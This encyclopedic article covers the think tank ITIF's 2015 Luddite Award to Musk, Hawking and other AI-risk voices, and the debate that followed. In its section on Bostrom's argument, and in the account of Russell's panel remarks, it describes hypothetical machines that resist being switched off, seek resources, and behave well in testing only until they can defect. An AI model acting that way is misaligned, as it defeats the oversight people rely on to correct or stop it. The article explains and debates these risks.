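# The 2015 Luddite Award to Artificial Intelligence "Alarmists"

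## How the award was made and what it answered

The 2015 Luddite Award was a mock prize for opposition to new technology, and it went to people who had warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity. It was named after the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s and whose name later became an insult for opponents of technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, announced the result on 19 January 2016. It gave the prize to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had "stirred fear and hysteria in 2015", and its list of candidates described them as "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The two people ITIF named were Elon Musk, head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and the Cambridge cosmologist Stephen Hawking.

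Robert D. Atkinson, ITIF's president, qualified the award's title in the same announcement, saying that neither Elon Musk nor Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite and that both were "pioneers of science and technology". He objected that they had frightened the public and given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society, and so had put support for AI research at risk. ITIF uses "neo-Luddite" for people and organizations today whose ideas or policies would hold back new technology.

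### ITIF and its prize

ITIF was founded in 2006 and describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan research and educational institute. Its mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. It openly presumes that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that public policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". It also favours public spending on research and skills, and counts among its successes the support it helped build for research funding in the American stimulus act of 2009. Atkinson, its founder, was previously vice president of another think tank, the Progressive Policy Institute, and directed its Technology & New Economy Project, according to the US Economic Development Administration's *Robert Atkinson*, a short biographical page.

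Corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund ITIF. It publishes the names of those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, and the current list, ITIF's *Our Supporters*, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the AI developer Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX. The list doesn't show who supported ITIF in 2015. Gizmodo used tax forms from the years before the award to trace donations from trade groups, and found that the main association of American cable companies gave ITIF $220,000 between the tax years 2011 and 2014. That averages about $55,000 a year, a small part of ITIF's budget, which was roughly $3.4 million in 2015.

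It is hard to say how much this matters for the award. The cable association opposed net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must treat all internet traffic alike. ITIF's prize lists in both years included a nominee accused of holding back broadband, so the donor and the think tank agreed on that subject. The AI nomination fits the pattern less well. Technology companies may well have preferred the public to stay calm about AI, but some of the loudest warnings came from within the industry, and no one could have predicted which side ITIF would take from its corporate funding alone.

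The prize was new. On 5 January 2015 ITIF released a report by Atkinson with ten nominees for 2014 and asked the public to choose the worst. The nominees included Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food, the French government's ban on free shipping for books bought from Amazon, and "the media and pundits" who claimed that robots were killing jobs. A month later ITIF announced that Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas had won for stopping Tesla from selling cars directly to consumers, with 34 percent of the vote. The National Rifle Association came second with 27 percent, for its opposition to "smart" guns, and the campaign group Stop Smart Meters received 15 percent.

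In HuffPost's *Anti-Tesla States Jabbed With Luddite 'Award'*, Atkinson said he hoped the prize would press lawmakers to repeal the bans, and that voters in those states would "vote a little differently" next time. New Jersey passed a law in March 2015 that allowed Tesla up to four dealerships, although nothing suggests that the prize led to it. ITIF (2015) praised the decision and rescinded the state's award.

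The AI "alarmists" were nominated for what they had said, unlike the other nine nominees for 2015. Six of those were public authorities that had made or blocked a rule, and three were lobbies or campaigners who wanted a particular product or practice stopped or held back. ITIF's definition of neo-Luddism was broad enough to cover speech. In its summary of the first report, ITIF said that modern Luddites had exchanged the sledgehammer for "bad ideas" and wanted a world in which "risk is close to zero". The 2014 list had also included pundits. New Jersey had its prize withdrawn after repealing a ban, but it is unclear what Musk or Hawking could have done to earn the same, other than retract their statements.

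In the first round, ITIF sided with Musk's car company against four state governments, but less than a year later Musk was the first person named in the second round's winning entry.

ITIF called the prize annual, but there seems to be no record of a third round. ITIF returned to the subject in June 2016 with a longer report on what it regarded as myths about AI (ITIF 2016). It attributed the criticism to "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" and also criticized predictions of mass unemployment, biased algorithms and the end of privacy.

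### The vote

The second round opened on 21 December 2015, when ITIF announced its ten nominees, started an online poll and promised a result in late January. Two of the nominations concerned AI. One was for the group that eventually won, and the other was for advocates of a ban on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. ITIF named Hawking in both groups, and named the linguist Noam Chomsky in the second.

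The remaining eight had little to do with AI:

- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing
- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels
- California's governor, for vetoing radio-frequency tags in driver's licences
- Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing" citizen science
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
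- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food
- Ohio and other states, for banning red light cameras

ITIF (2015) asked readers, in the summary of its nominee report, to pick whoever had "done the most to smash the engines of innovation". The AI "alarmists" came first with 27 percent of the vote after about a month of voting.

The winner's 27 percent was a clear plurality, nearly three times an even share among the ten nominees. Still, almost three in four voters thought something else on the list was worse. A year earlier, the National Rifle Association had finished second with the same share.

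ITIF did not publish the number of voters or any figures for the other nominees, so the margin over the runner-up is unknown. HuffPost reported nearly 1,600 voters for the previous round, which ran on SurveyMonkey. Nothing confirms that turnout was similar the second time, but if it was, 27 percent would be about 430 people.

More votes would not have changed much, because the voters selected themselves. A pollster who draws a random sample of the public can estimate the margin of error. The voters in an open web poll are whoever hears of it and cares enough to take part, and they are likely to already follow the organisation that runs it. ITIF had also chosen the candidates and written the case against each. The result is therefore evidence that more participants picked the AI warnings than any other item on ITIF's list. It does not show how many Americans, or even how many of the voters,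 found the warnings foolish, since a voter could think Musk mistaken and still choose the item on red light cameras.

Atkinson said the aim was to point out "glaring examples" of resistance to innovation so that policymakers would recognise the pattern, and ITIF did not present the poll as research. A vote suited that aim because it produced a winner, and so a second round of news.

### The warnings

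The remarks ITIF had in mind were mostly short. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a long and rather technical book on what might happen if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence. Musk recommended it on Twitter that year and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. In October 2014 he went further and spoke of "summoning the demon". Atkinson quoted only this phrase of Musk's when he announced the award, and said that such comments take "us two steps back".

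In a BBC interview in December 2014, Hawking warned that developing "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". His reason, as Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) summarises it, was that machines could redesign themselves at a rate biological evolution could not match. "Full" artificial intelligence meant a machine with the whole range of human abilities, which did not exist, and Hawking said only that developing it could have this result.

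Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them in January 2015. He placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. He was the mildest of the three, and ITIF did not always include him. Its press releases on the nominations and the result attribute the warnings only to Musk and Hawking. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015), a news item that quotes ITIF's report at length, lists Gates beside them as a nominee.

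Although the award was for 2015, Bostrom's book, Musk's two remarks and Hawking's interview all date from 2014. They were already public when ITIF released its first list of nominees in January 2015, but they did not appear on it. Only Gates's comment dates from 2015.

Concern about AI gained wider support in 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, published two open letters that year, one supporting research to keep AI safe and beneficial and one opposing offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI researchers endorsed them, according to FLI's *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*. ITIF also paid more attention to the subject that year. On 30 June it held a public event called *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015). In the invitation, ITIF named Musk and Gates and wrote that such fears had "gripped the popular imagination".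 ITIF had thus already entered the dispute six months before the nomination.

### Why a machine with ill-chosen goals looked dangerous

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a machine intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. None existed in 2015. AI systems could recognise speech or steer an experimental car, but each was good at its own task and useless at others. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who study such risks think even a modest probability deserves attention because, unlike after an ordinary disaster, humanity could not recover or learn from the mistake.

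Bostrom begins by separating intelligence from goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end, and he thinks almost any level of that skill can go with almost any end. For example, a chess program may become better than every human player, but the improvement doesn't make it care about its opponent's feelings. There is no reason to assume that a much more capable machine would discover and adopt human values by itself, so its designers would have to put them in.

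That is harder than it sounds, because people seldom state everything they want. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make us smile. The easiest way to do that might be to paralyse human facial muscles into a permanent grin. Each obvious fix to the instruction leaves another loophole, and a very capable machine would be very good at finding them.

The next step in the argument is that even a trivial goal could be dangerous. Staying switched on, keeping its present goal, becoming more capable and acquiring more resources would help a machine achieve whatever it is trying to do. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might turn it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and they use land, energy and raw materials that could go into paperclips. If the machine were powerful enough to get its way, the outcome for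 humanity would be as bad as if it had been malicious.

The argument that engineers could not simply notice the fault and correct it, as they do with other machines, depends on how far the machine surpasses them and how quickly. Hawking's point about redesign is that a machine that can improve its own design may become better at improving it, and could pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it before its makers had time to react. Bostrom adds that good behaviour in testing would prove little, because a machine that understood its situation would have reason to cooperate while it was weak, whatever its goal, and to stop once nobody could prevent it.

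A critic can dispute several steps of this argument. Perhaps nobody will build a machine that pursues one fixed goal so single-mindedly, or perhaps machines will improve slowly enough to give people years to find and fix mistakes. Bostrom offered no experiment to settle these points, and nobody could have run one in 2014 because the machines did not yet exist. The argument's force comes from its claim that ordinary engineering, which relies on trial and error, might fail on the one occasion when an error could not be corrected.

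According to the ITIF report, as quoted by The Kurzweil Library, Bostrom argues that the goals of AI will cease to be compatible with those of humans and that superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". The claim about incompatible goals is a fair, if compressed, account of the problem, but the rest is ITIF's own wording and adds a hostile motive that the argument does not need. In the paperclip case, people die because they are in the way. The paraphrase also turns a conditional danger into a forecast. Atkinson then placed the warnings in a tradition of "paranoia about evil machines" more than 200 years old, and pointed to recent films such as *Ex Machina* and *Terminator: Genisys*. This is misleading as a description of Bostrom's book but harder to dismiss as an account of how the idea reached the public, because Musk himself had used the word "demon".

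## ITIF's case against the alarm

Atkinson gave his reasons for nominating the AI "alarmists" in the report that ITIF published with its list in December 2015. The Guardian (Price, 2015, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*), The Kurzweil Library and Gizmodo quoted the passage on AI at length. The account below is based on their quotations, ITIF's press releases and Atkinson's public remarks that year. He made the argument in scattered sentences, and it is more persuasive with its steps in order.

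### Why slower AI would be costly

The argument begins with living standards. When ITIF opened the first round of the prize in January 2015, Atkinson called the need to raise them rapidly "the central challenge of our time" and said that innovation was essential to meeting it. Innovation raises living standards through productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work. A country can raise its output for a while by having more people work or work longer hours, but over generations it grows richer mainly because better tools and methods make each hour yield more.

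Small differences in growth add up. Income per person doubles in about seventy years if it grows by 1 percent a year, and in about thirty-five if it grows by 2 percent. A policy that cut growth by half a percentage point would go unnoticed in any single year, but after a generation it would leave people clearly poorer than they could have been. ITIF warned that a society unwilling to take risks and introduce new technologies would be "consigned to stagnation". That concern helps explain why ITIF put a veto of radio tags in driver's licences on the same list as a warning about human extinction. It saw both as examples of a habit whose small harms accumulate.

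AI matters in this argument because so many industries could use it. IBTimes UK (2015) quoted ITIF on the "enormous benefits to society", and when ITIF (2016) announced the award, it tied faster AI development directly to productivity, jobs and wages. If the benefits are that large, delay harms people, including patients who would have been diagnosed earlier and workers who would have earned more. Nobody can identify them, so they don't complain to newspapers or hire lobbyists, whereas people harmed by a new machine can do both. ITIF could reasonably say that somebody ought to speak for the people harmed by delay.

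### How a warning was supposed to do harm

Musk and Hawking built no barriers to AI, so the economic premises count against them only with a further claim about psychology and politics. Atkinson made that claim in the award announcement, saying that stories of doom spook "policymakers and the public" and that support for research, development and adoption is then likely to erode. ITIF expected both public and private investors to hold back.

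The December report suggested a motive for the legislators. Atkinson asked, as quoted by The Kurzweil Library, which of them would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". The question is a joke about a real incentive. A politician who votes for AI research gets little credit if it leads to a better medical scan fifteen years later, but might get a lot of blame if something goes badly wrong. Even a politician who thinks the danger very unlikely may decide it's safest to leave the subject alone. Atkinson expected some funding to survive, but thought it might go to research on "how to control, rather than enable AI".

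He had held a version of this view for some time. ITIF (2013) complained in an earlier essay that American Luddites not only wrote books and articles but "constantly press lawmakers and regulators to take action". Its examples included Katherine Albrecht, author of the book *Spychips*, who testified at government hearings, and groups campaigning against smart electricity meters. These campaigners asked officials to restrict a particular product. Atkinson's claim about AI involves a less direct link between opinion and policy, because the fear alone was supposed to do the damage, whether or not the person who raised it had asked for any restriction.

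Atkinson's last argument was that it was premature to worry. He wrote that IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, and a thermostat that learns its owner's habits were impressive, but that anyone who thought such devices could take over the world misunderstood what AI was. He left open whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but thought that if they did, it would be "more like a century than a decade" away. On this argument, the warnings would harm people alive now, while the danger was so distant that later generations, richer and better informed about the actual machines, could deal with it.

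Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. Few economists would dispute that productivity drives living standards in the long run, but one who agrees may still doubt that a remark by Hawking changes a research budget. There is no objection to warning early about a remote danger if the warnings do no harm, and even harmful warnings may be justified if the danger is closer than Atkinson thought, or bad enough. The argument also doesn't depend on the warnings being false, since a true one would frighten legislators just as much.

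In the passages in circulation, Atkinson did not estimate how much funding AI might lose, how much growth would suffer, or how likely the catastrophe was. Those estimates matter a great deal because he was comparing a probable loss of unknown size with an improbable loss of everything. ITIF made much the same case against a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that robots could spare soldiers' lives.

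### The panel of June 2015

Atkinson had already made the argument to four researchers who knew the field, at an ITIF event on 30 June 2015. Daniel Castro, then ITIF's vice president, gave the introduction. Three accounts of the discussion mostly agree: ITIF's own summary (*Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*) and reports by the news sites InsideSources and FedScoop (*Is artificial intelligence a threat?*).

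Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said that the outcome depended on what people did beforehand. He thought there was "not nearly enough work" on preventing AI from becoming a threat. He expected it to be difficult to give machines the right goals, partly because people disagree about values, and he worried about machines that learned to avoid being turned off. He compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change, problems that innovation had created and whose damage may become irreversible.

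Nate Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that studies how to make highly capable AI safe. He thought AI could be catastrophic if people handled it badly, but he told the audience that the call to action was not "Stop doing AI." He objected that the field spent billions of dollars and thousands of person-years a year on making machines more capable, and very little on making them conform to human goals.

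Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University was the most doubtful about superhuman machines. She thought computers could become very good at one task, such as chess, but did not foresee anyone combining language, planning and the other abilities in a single system. She disliked the idea of limiting innovation, and pointed out that every technology, even a hair dryer, carries some danger. She was close to Atkinson on most of this, but she wanted more research money for building protections into future AI.

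The fourth guest, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, was more concerned about who would make the decisions. He advised the public to think about AI in terms of the specific problems people would use it for. He said researchers were "an arrogant crew" who thought they knew best and needed outside help. He told FedScoop afterwards that applicants for grants from the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic computer science, should explain the social implications of their work. He wanted this to make researchers think about where their work was heading, and didn't want an ethics panel to review the explanations.

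Estimates of when machines might reach superhuman intelligence ran from 5 to 150 years. ITIF did not record who gave which figure, and a range that wide is more a sign of ignorance than a forecast. But it shows that Atkinson had heard experts disagree about the date at his own event, and in December he still wrote that the long wait "should not be debatable".

The panelists agreed on more than the later award suggests. None of them argued against AI research or denied its benefits, and they generally thought researchers should work on making machines perform as designed, without unintended consequences. According to ITIF's summary, Atkinson agreed that such work "should be happening now". He told the audience he supported funding for safety measures and wanted AI research as a whole to double or triple.

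According to InsideSources, he scolded the other panellists for earlier statements that suggested to policymakers and the media that "we could all die", and FedScoop reported that he accused some of them of advocating Luddism. He said progress could reverse if people talked about AI in apocalyptic terms. Soares replied that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be "a huge frickin' deal".

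### Safety work and scare talk

Atkinson therefore objected largely to the tone and publicity of the warnings. He and the people he criticised both wanted more AI research, including some on safety, but he asked them to stop describing the worst case in public. He drew the distinction most clearly in a comment to CNET, which ITIF later reproduced on its website, saying it was "not inappropriate" to ask that AI be developed safely and responsibly, but "their tone scares people".

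Atkinson also said in the award announcement that it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research to make AI safe. FedScoop noted that Musk had given $7 million to researchers studying the risks of AI the week of the panel. By Atkinson's own standard, that money was well spent and only the speeches were objectionable.

This position has some merit. People who design aircraft or nuclear plants routinely discuss catastrophic failures in technical language, and the public rarely hears of it. If AI safety became an ordinary branch of engineering, it might get steadier funding and attract better researchers than it would as a cause associated with the end of the world. Soares himself gave Atkinson some support when he said it was "really hard" for him to appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

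But Soares's remark suggests that speakers have limited control over how their words reach the public. A researcher can describe a conditional risk in measured terms, and the interview may still run below a picture of a red-eyed robot. ITIF also used such imagery. It listed the year's film villains in its invitation to the panel and ended its written summary by supposing that Sarah Connor, the heroine of the Terminator films, would agree with the panel's conclusions.

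A larger difficulty is that people who ask for money to prevent a harm have to say what the harm is. In 2015, safety research of the kind Russell and Soares wanted was a tiny field with no commercial customers. Its case for public or charitable funding rested on the possibility that very capable machines could do irreversible harm. Many of its advocates would gladly have dropped phrases like Musk's "demon", but Atkinson could not easily ask them to leave out the harm itself. The panellists he rebuked were not known for such lurid language, and according to InsideSources, the suggestion that people could die bothered him more than any particular wording.

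The December report also blurred the distinction he had drawn in June. It described research on how to control AI, which he had supported on the panel, as what would remain once useful funding dried up. Someone who read only that report would have had trouble guessing that he favoured such research. Atkinson may have held both positions because he wanted quiet safety research as a modest share of a much larger budget, and feared that publicity would make it the only part legislators would fund. The Future of Life Institute published a reply by Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark that quotes harsher phrases from the report, including "AI detractors" and "Luddite-induced paranoia".

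### The "myths" report of 2016

Five months after the award, Atkinson (2016) made the case at greater length in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*. He argued against five beliefs about AI, the last of which was that it would cause human extinction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Roger Schank were among those who gave him comments.

On jobs, Atkinson argued that nearly all AI was "narrow", built to do one thing well, while most occupations involve many tasks. Where AI did save labour, the cost savings would return to the economy as lower prices or higher wages. People would spend the money on other goods and services, and the businesses supplying them would hire more workers. He expected AI to raise productivity growth modestly, as earlier technologies had, without changing the total number of jobs.

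That forecast is slightly at odds with his statement, in the same summary, that the cost of developing AI more slowly would be "enormous", since delaying a technology with modest benefits should cause only a modest loss. Compounding can explain most of the discrepancy. If AI raised annual growth from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, incomes after thirty years would be about 16 percent higher than without it, which is a large sum for a whole country. Still, a few years' delay would reduce this benefit without eliminating it, so the trade against a risk of extinction looks less one-sided than Atkinson's language implied.

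He answered the other everyday worries briefly. People would lose some skills to machines, as most lost the ability to ride a horse, and would gain others. Existing privacy laws would cover data that AI systems analysed. Algorithms might reproduce the bias in their data, but in most cases he expected them to be less biased than the people they assisted. He asked readers to count the mistakes AI would prevent as well as those it would make. This is a sound way to judge a system for reading X-rays, where a hospital can compare the machine's errors with its doctors'. It is less helpful for judging the risk of a one-time disaster, which no number of better diagnoses would make up for.

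Atkinson opened his reply on extinction by saying that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich". He argued that growth in the processing power of silicon chips was slowing, and that progress in AI outside deep learning, the technique of training large networks of simple units on data, was "relatively modest". He also argued that minds and machines were completely different systems, so even major advances in computing were highly unlikely to produce human intellect, imagination or adaptability. He quoted Brooks's remark that people who see a machine perform one task well wrongly assume that it has general competence.

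These were respectable reasons in 2016 to expect slow progress. Brooks in particular was warning against a real mistake, since a person who plays excellent chess can usually also hold a conversation, and a chess program cannot. But the exception for deep learning was significant, because rapid progress in that one technique would make the forecast wrong if the technique applied widely.

Atkinson's remaining reason does not depend on the date. He wrote that even if someone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, people would keep control of it, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". He thought the market already worked this way for other technologies. Atkinson assumed that builders could tell in advance whether a machine was safe, which Bostrom had questioned. Manufacturers sold asbestos and leaded petrol for decades before the harm became plain enough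 to stop them. Society survived those errors and corrected them, but Atkinson did not explain why a company would recognise a dangerous AI system sooner, or what would happen if it didn't.

His general rule, which he called the innovation principle, was to assume that a technology will be good and deal with risks "if and when they arise". He rejected the precautionary principle, under which the promoters of a new technology must show that it is safe before others accept it. Yet he ended the report by urging governments to spend much more on AI research, including research to make it "safer, more secure, and more transparent", and he called for an open and frank discussion of the challenges. He had also supported safety work on the panel, although his rule seemed to postpone such work until there was a problem to solve.

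His view of the long term hardened between December 2015, when he thought it debatable whether fully autonomous machines would ever exist, and June 2016, when he called human-level machines "unlikely". He repeated the argument in July in a HuffPost opinion piece, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, timed for a White House discussion of AI that week. He again named Bostrom, Musk, Gates and Hawking, and regretted that the public had become "so technophobic" as to take such claims seriously.

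### From alarmists to bans

The debate revived in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public. In March, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, responded within days with a statement, *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023), and used the headline to urge the industry to accelerate instead.

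The center then published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), which attributed worries about generative AI, software that produces text, images and music on request, to a familiar cycle of panic over new technology. The paper recommended that lawmakers "hit pause" on legislation aimed directly at generative AI until the hysteria had passed, while FLI was calling for a pause in AI training. ITIF's announcement, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), quoted Castro urging policymakers to "remain calm".

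The theory is clearly useful because many past alarms about new machines did fade, but it is a weak guide to any particular alarm. It describes a cycle in how people react to technology, which can't show whether a given technology is dangerous. A lawmaker who waits for the fear to subside will also wait when the fear is justified.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. David Moschella, a non-resident senior fellow at ITIF, wrote its reply, *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). He called the signatories alarmists but not Luddites.

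Moschella objected to comparing AI with viruses and the atomic bomb. He argued that viruses need to be contained, whereas AI is a valuable tool that people want to use, and that AI, unlike the bomb, is not mainly a military technology. He thought climate change was a better parallel, because the harm builds up over time and decades of warnings and summits have produced gradual adjustment. Russell had made the same comparison on ITIF's panel eight years earlier and drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that a society that responds gradually may act too late to undo the damage. The analogy can't settle which of them is right about AI, because they disagreed about whether the harm would arrive slowly and leave time to correct it.

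He then divided the fears into twelve and dealt with each separately. He argued that better data would reduce bias, other AI systems would detect faked videos, and hot lines between governments might help control autonomous weapons. General intelligence beyond the human level would not arrive "for a very long time, if ever", he wrote, and machines turning against people remained "the stuff of science fiction". Dividing the problem this way works well for deepfakes or plagiarism but less well for loss of control, which he dismissed for lack of evidence and offered no remedy for.

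Moschella said his first thought was that so many experts "must be seeing something that I don't". He listened to their interviews, heard only fears he already knew, and was not convinced. Interviews are a poor source of technical arguments, but people who want the world to change its priorities can fairly be expected to explain why in public. The underlying disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Moschella wanted those who warned of disaster to provide evidence that humans would lose control, while many of the signatories would have required companies to show that humans would keep it.

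His policy advice was milder than the title. He wanted governments to first see how well existing laws applied to AI, and not to regulate in a hurry. He accepted that audits of algorithms, review boards and privacy rules could "all play a role".

Atkinson kept to the economic side of the argument. In November 2023 he told a Senate forum on AI that ITIF did not expect drastic structural changes in the economy or the labour market, and that change would probably be gradual (Atkinson, 2023). Two years later he turned to the period of the original Luddites. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Atkinson (2025) disputed critics' frequent claim that British workers waited more than fifty years to benefit from the Industrial Revolution, calling it contested at best and possibly wrong. The timing matters to his case because the promise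 that innovation raises living standards is less attractive to people who would have to wait half a century for it.

By 2026 Castro had succeeded Atkinson as president. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and ITIF (2026) replied that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake". Castro listed AI's benefits as medical breakthroughs, scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs for American families. Apart from the emphasis on household costs, the list is consistent with Atkinson's position in 2015.

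The rest of ITIF's case had changed. Atkinson had worried mainly about research funding and had imagined what a nervous legislator might do, while Castro was responding to two legislators who wanted to ban the technology. The summary of ITIF's statement said that a ban in the United States would give China "a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". Atkinson's 2016 summary had not mentioned rivalry with China, which makes restraint in one country look futile as well as harmful. The new summary also did not rely on the danger being a century away. Castro acknowledged that advanced AI presented "real questions" which policymakers should "continue to take seriously".

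## How AI researchers and risk scholars answered

Stuart Russell, who had sat on ITIF's panel in June 2015, wrote a reply to Atkinson with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI published it on 24 December, three days after the nominations came out. Russell and Tegmark called ITIF's report "surprisingly polemic" and contrasted it with the filmed testimony of experts Atkinson himself had invited. Tegmark had a stake in the matter because FLI had published both open letters of 2015 and distributed the money Musk gave for research on AI safety.

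### The reply by Russell and Tegmark

Russell and Tegmark attributed three claims to ITIF. The first was that the people promoting research to keep AI safe and useful, which Russell and Tegmark called beneficial-AI research, were Luddites and "AI detractors". The second was that an arms race in autonomous weapons was nothing to worry about, while trying to stop it would harm the field and national security. The third was that long-term safety research was unnecessary and might lead to AI losing its funding.

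They answered the charge of Luddism by saying that thousands of AI researchers, including many leading experts in companies and universities, had endorsed the two open letters. The signatures are good evidence that AI researchers did not regard safety work as an attack on their field. The signatures are weaker evidence of what researchers thought of the remarks ITIF had complained about, because someone could sign a letter asking for research on reliable AI and still dislike Musk's talk of demons.

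On autonomous weapons, they compared AI researchers to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Both sciences flourished afterwards, and the two men cited President Richard Nixon for the view that the bans did not harm American security. The comparison is a good answer to the fear that a ban would damage the science. It is less reassuring about security, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a large weapons programme, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory.

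On long-term safety, they first disputed Atkinson's statement that the distance to fully autonomous machines "should not be debatable". Scientific questions are debatable by definition, they replied, and AI researchers disagreed widely about the date. They also thought the hardest safety problems might take decades to solve, which was a reason to start early. Atkinson had called it premature to worry about Skynet, the computer network in the Terminator films, becoming self-aware. They dismissed self-awareness as a "red herring". Bostrom's argument doesn't require it, because his paperclip machine only has to be very good at getting paperclips made.

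Russell and Tegmark were not entirely fair to Atkinson. They left out the first half of his sentence, in which he granted that it was "a debatable question" whether full autonomy would ever come. Price quoted the whole sentence in the Guardian. Russell and Tegmark also wrote that Atkinson gave no argument for his view, although he had offered Watson and the learning thermostat as examples of how limited AI was. The argument was weak, since a thermostat sold in 2015 is poor evidence about the machines of 2050. They naturally inferred that he thought safety research unnecessary. But in the passage Price quoted, he called worry premature and did not say that, and Russell had been on the panel in June when Atkinson supported such research.

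Their most serious accusation was that Atkinson appeared to want researchers to "hide potential risks to humanity" rather than endanger funding. They had better grounds for this one, because he had scolded the panellists for suggesting that people could die.

The answers all depend on the idea that safety research is part of building AI. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge isn't opposing the bridge or taking money away from it, because a bridge that falls down is useless. Russell and Tegmark likewise wrote that their aim was to ensure the "continuation" of AI research by guaranteeing that AI remained beneficial. They expected that a few conspicuous failures of control would otherwise damage public confidence and slow the field.

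Atkinson's report had contrasted research on how to control AI with research on how to enable it, as though funding one took money from the other. Russell and Tegmark rejected this contrast. If a more capable machine is also harder to direct, then learning to direct it is part of making it useful, and ITIF should have wanted that work as much as anyone. But this argument holds only if the safety problem is real and researchers can make progress on it before the machines exist. Someone who believed, as Atkinson did, that such machines were a century away could accept the bridge comparison and still think it was too early to work on their safety.

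Russell and Tegmark ended their reply more warmly, praising ITIF's "distinguished record" of opposing policies that arise from ignorance of technology. They said they hoped it would return to that tradition.

### What Turing and Wiener wrote

Russell and Tegmark also argued that ITIF had implicitly called Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener Luddites, since both had said superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. In their view, a definition of Luddism that covered Musk would have to cover Turing and Wiener too. Turing laid the theoretical foundations of computer science in the 1930s. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

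They were right about Turing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a people destroys its machines for fear of being ruled by them. However, the remark was brief and Turing did not sound alarmed. He proposed no research to prevent the outcome, and he expected intellectuals who feared for their jobs to oppose thinking machines.

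Wiener's argument differs from the one Russell and Tegmark attributed to him. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) was concerned with machines that learn and work quickly, some of which already existed, and his case did not depend on superhuman intelligence. He expected the human brain to remain better than any machine at some level for a long time. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it. It reviewed the record of past games and changed how much weight it gave to each feature of a position, so its programmer could no longer foresee its moves.

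Wiener thought that whoever builds a machine cannot always step in and change what it is doing, though many people assumed they could. A machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands how it went about it, and by then criticism is useless. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner might be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

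Wiener's more frightening example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. He concluded that anyone using a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

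This is recognisably Bostrom's problem of ill-chosen goals, described 54 years earlier and without superintelligence. It supports Russell and Tegmark's case better than their own summary of it does, because showing that human-level machines are far off would not answer Wiener. He also rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better the result will be. That is almost a direct reply to ITIF, which wanted AI development accelerated.

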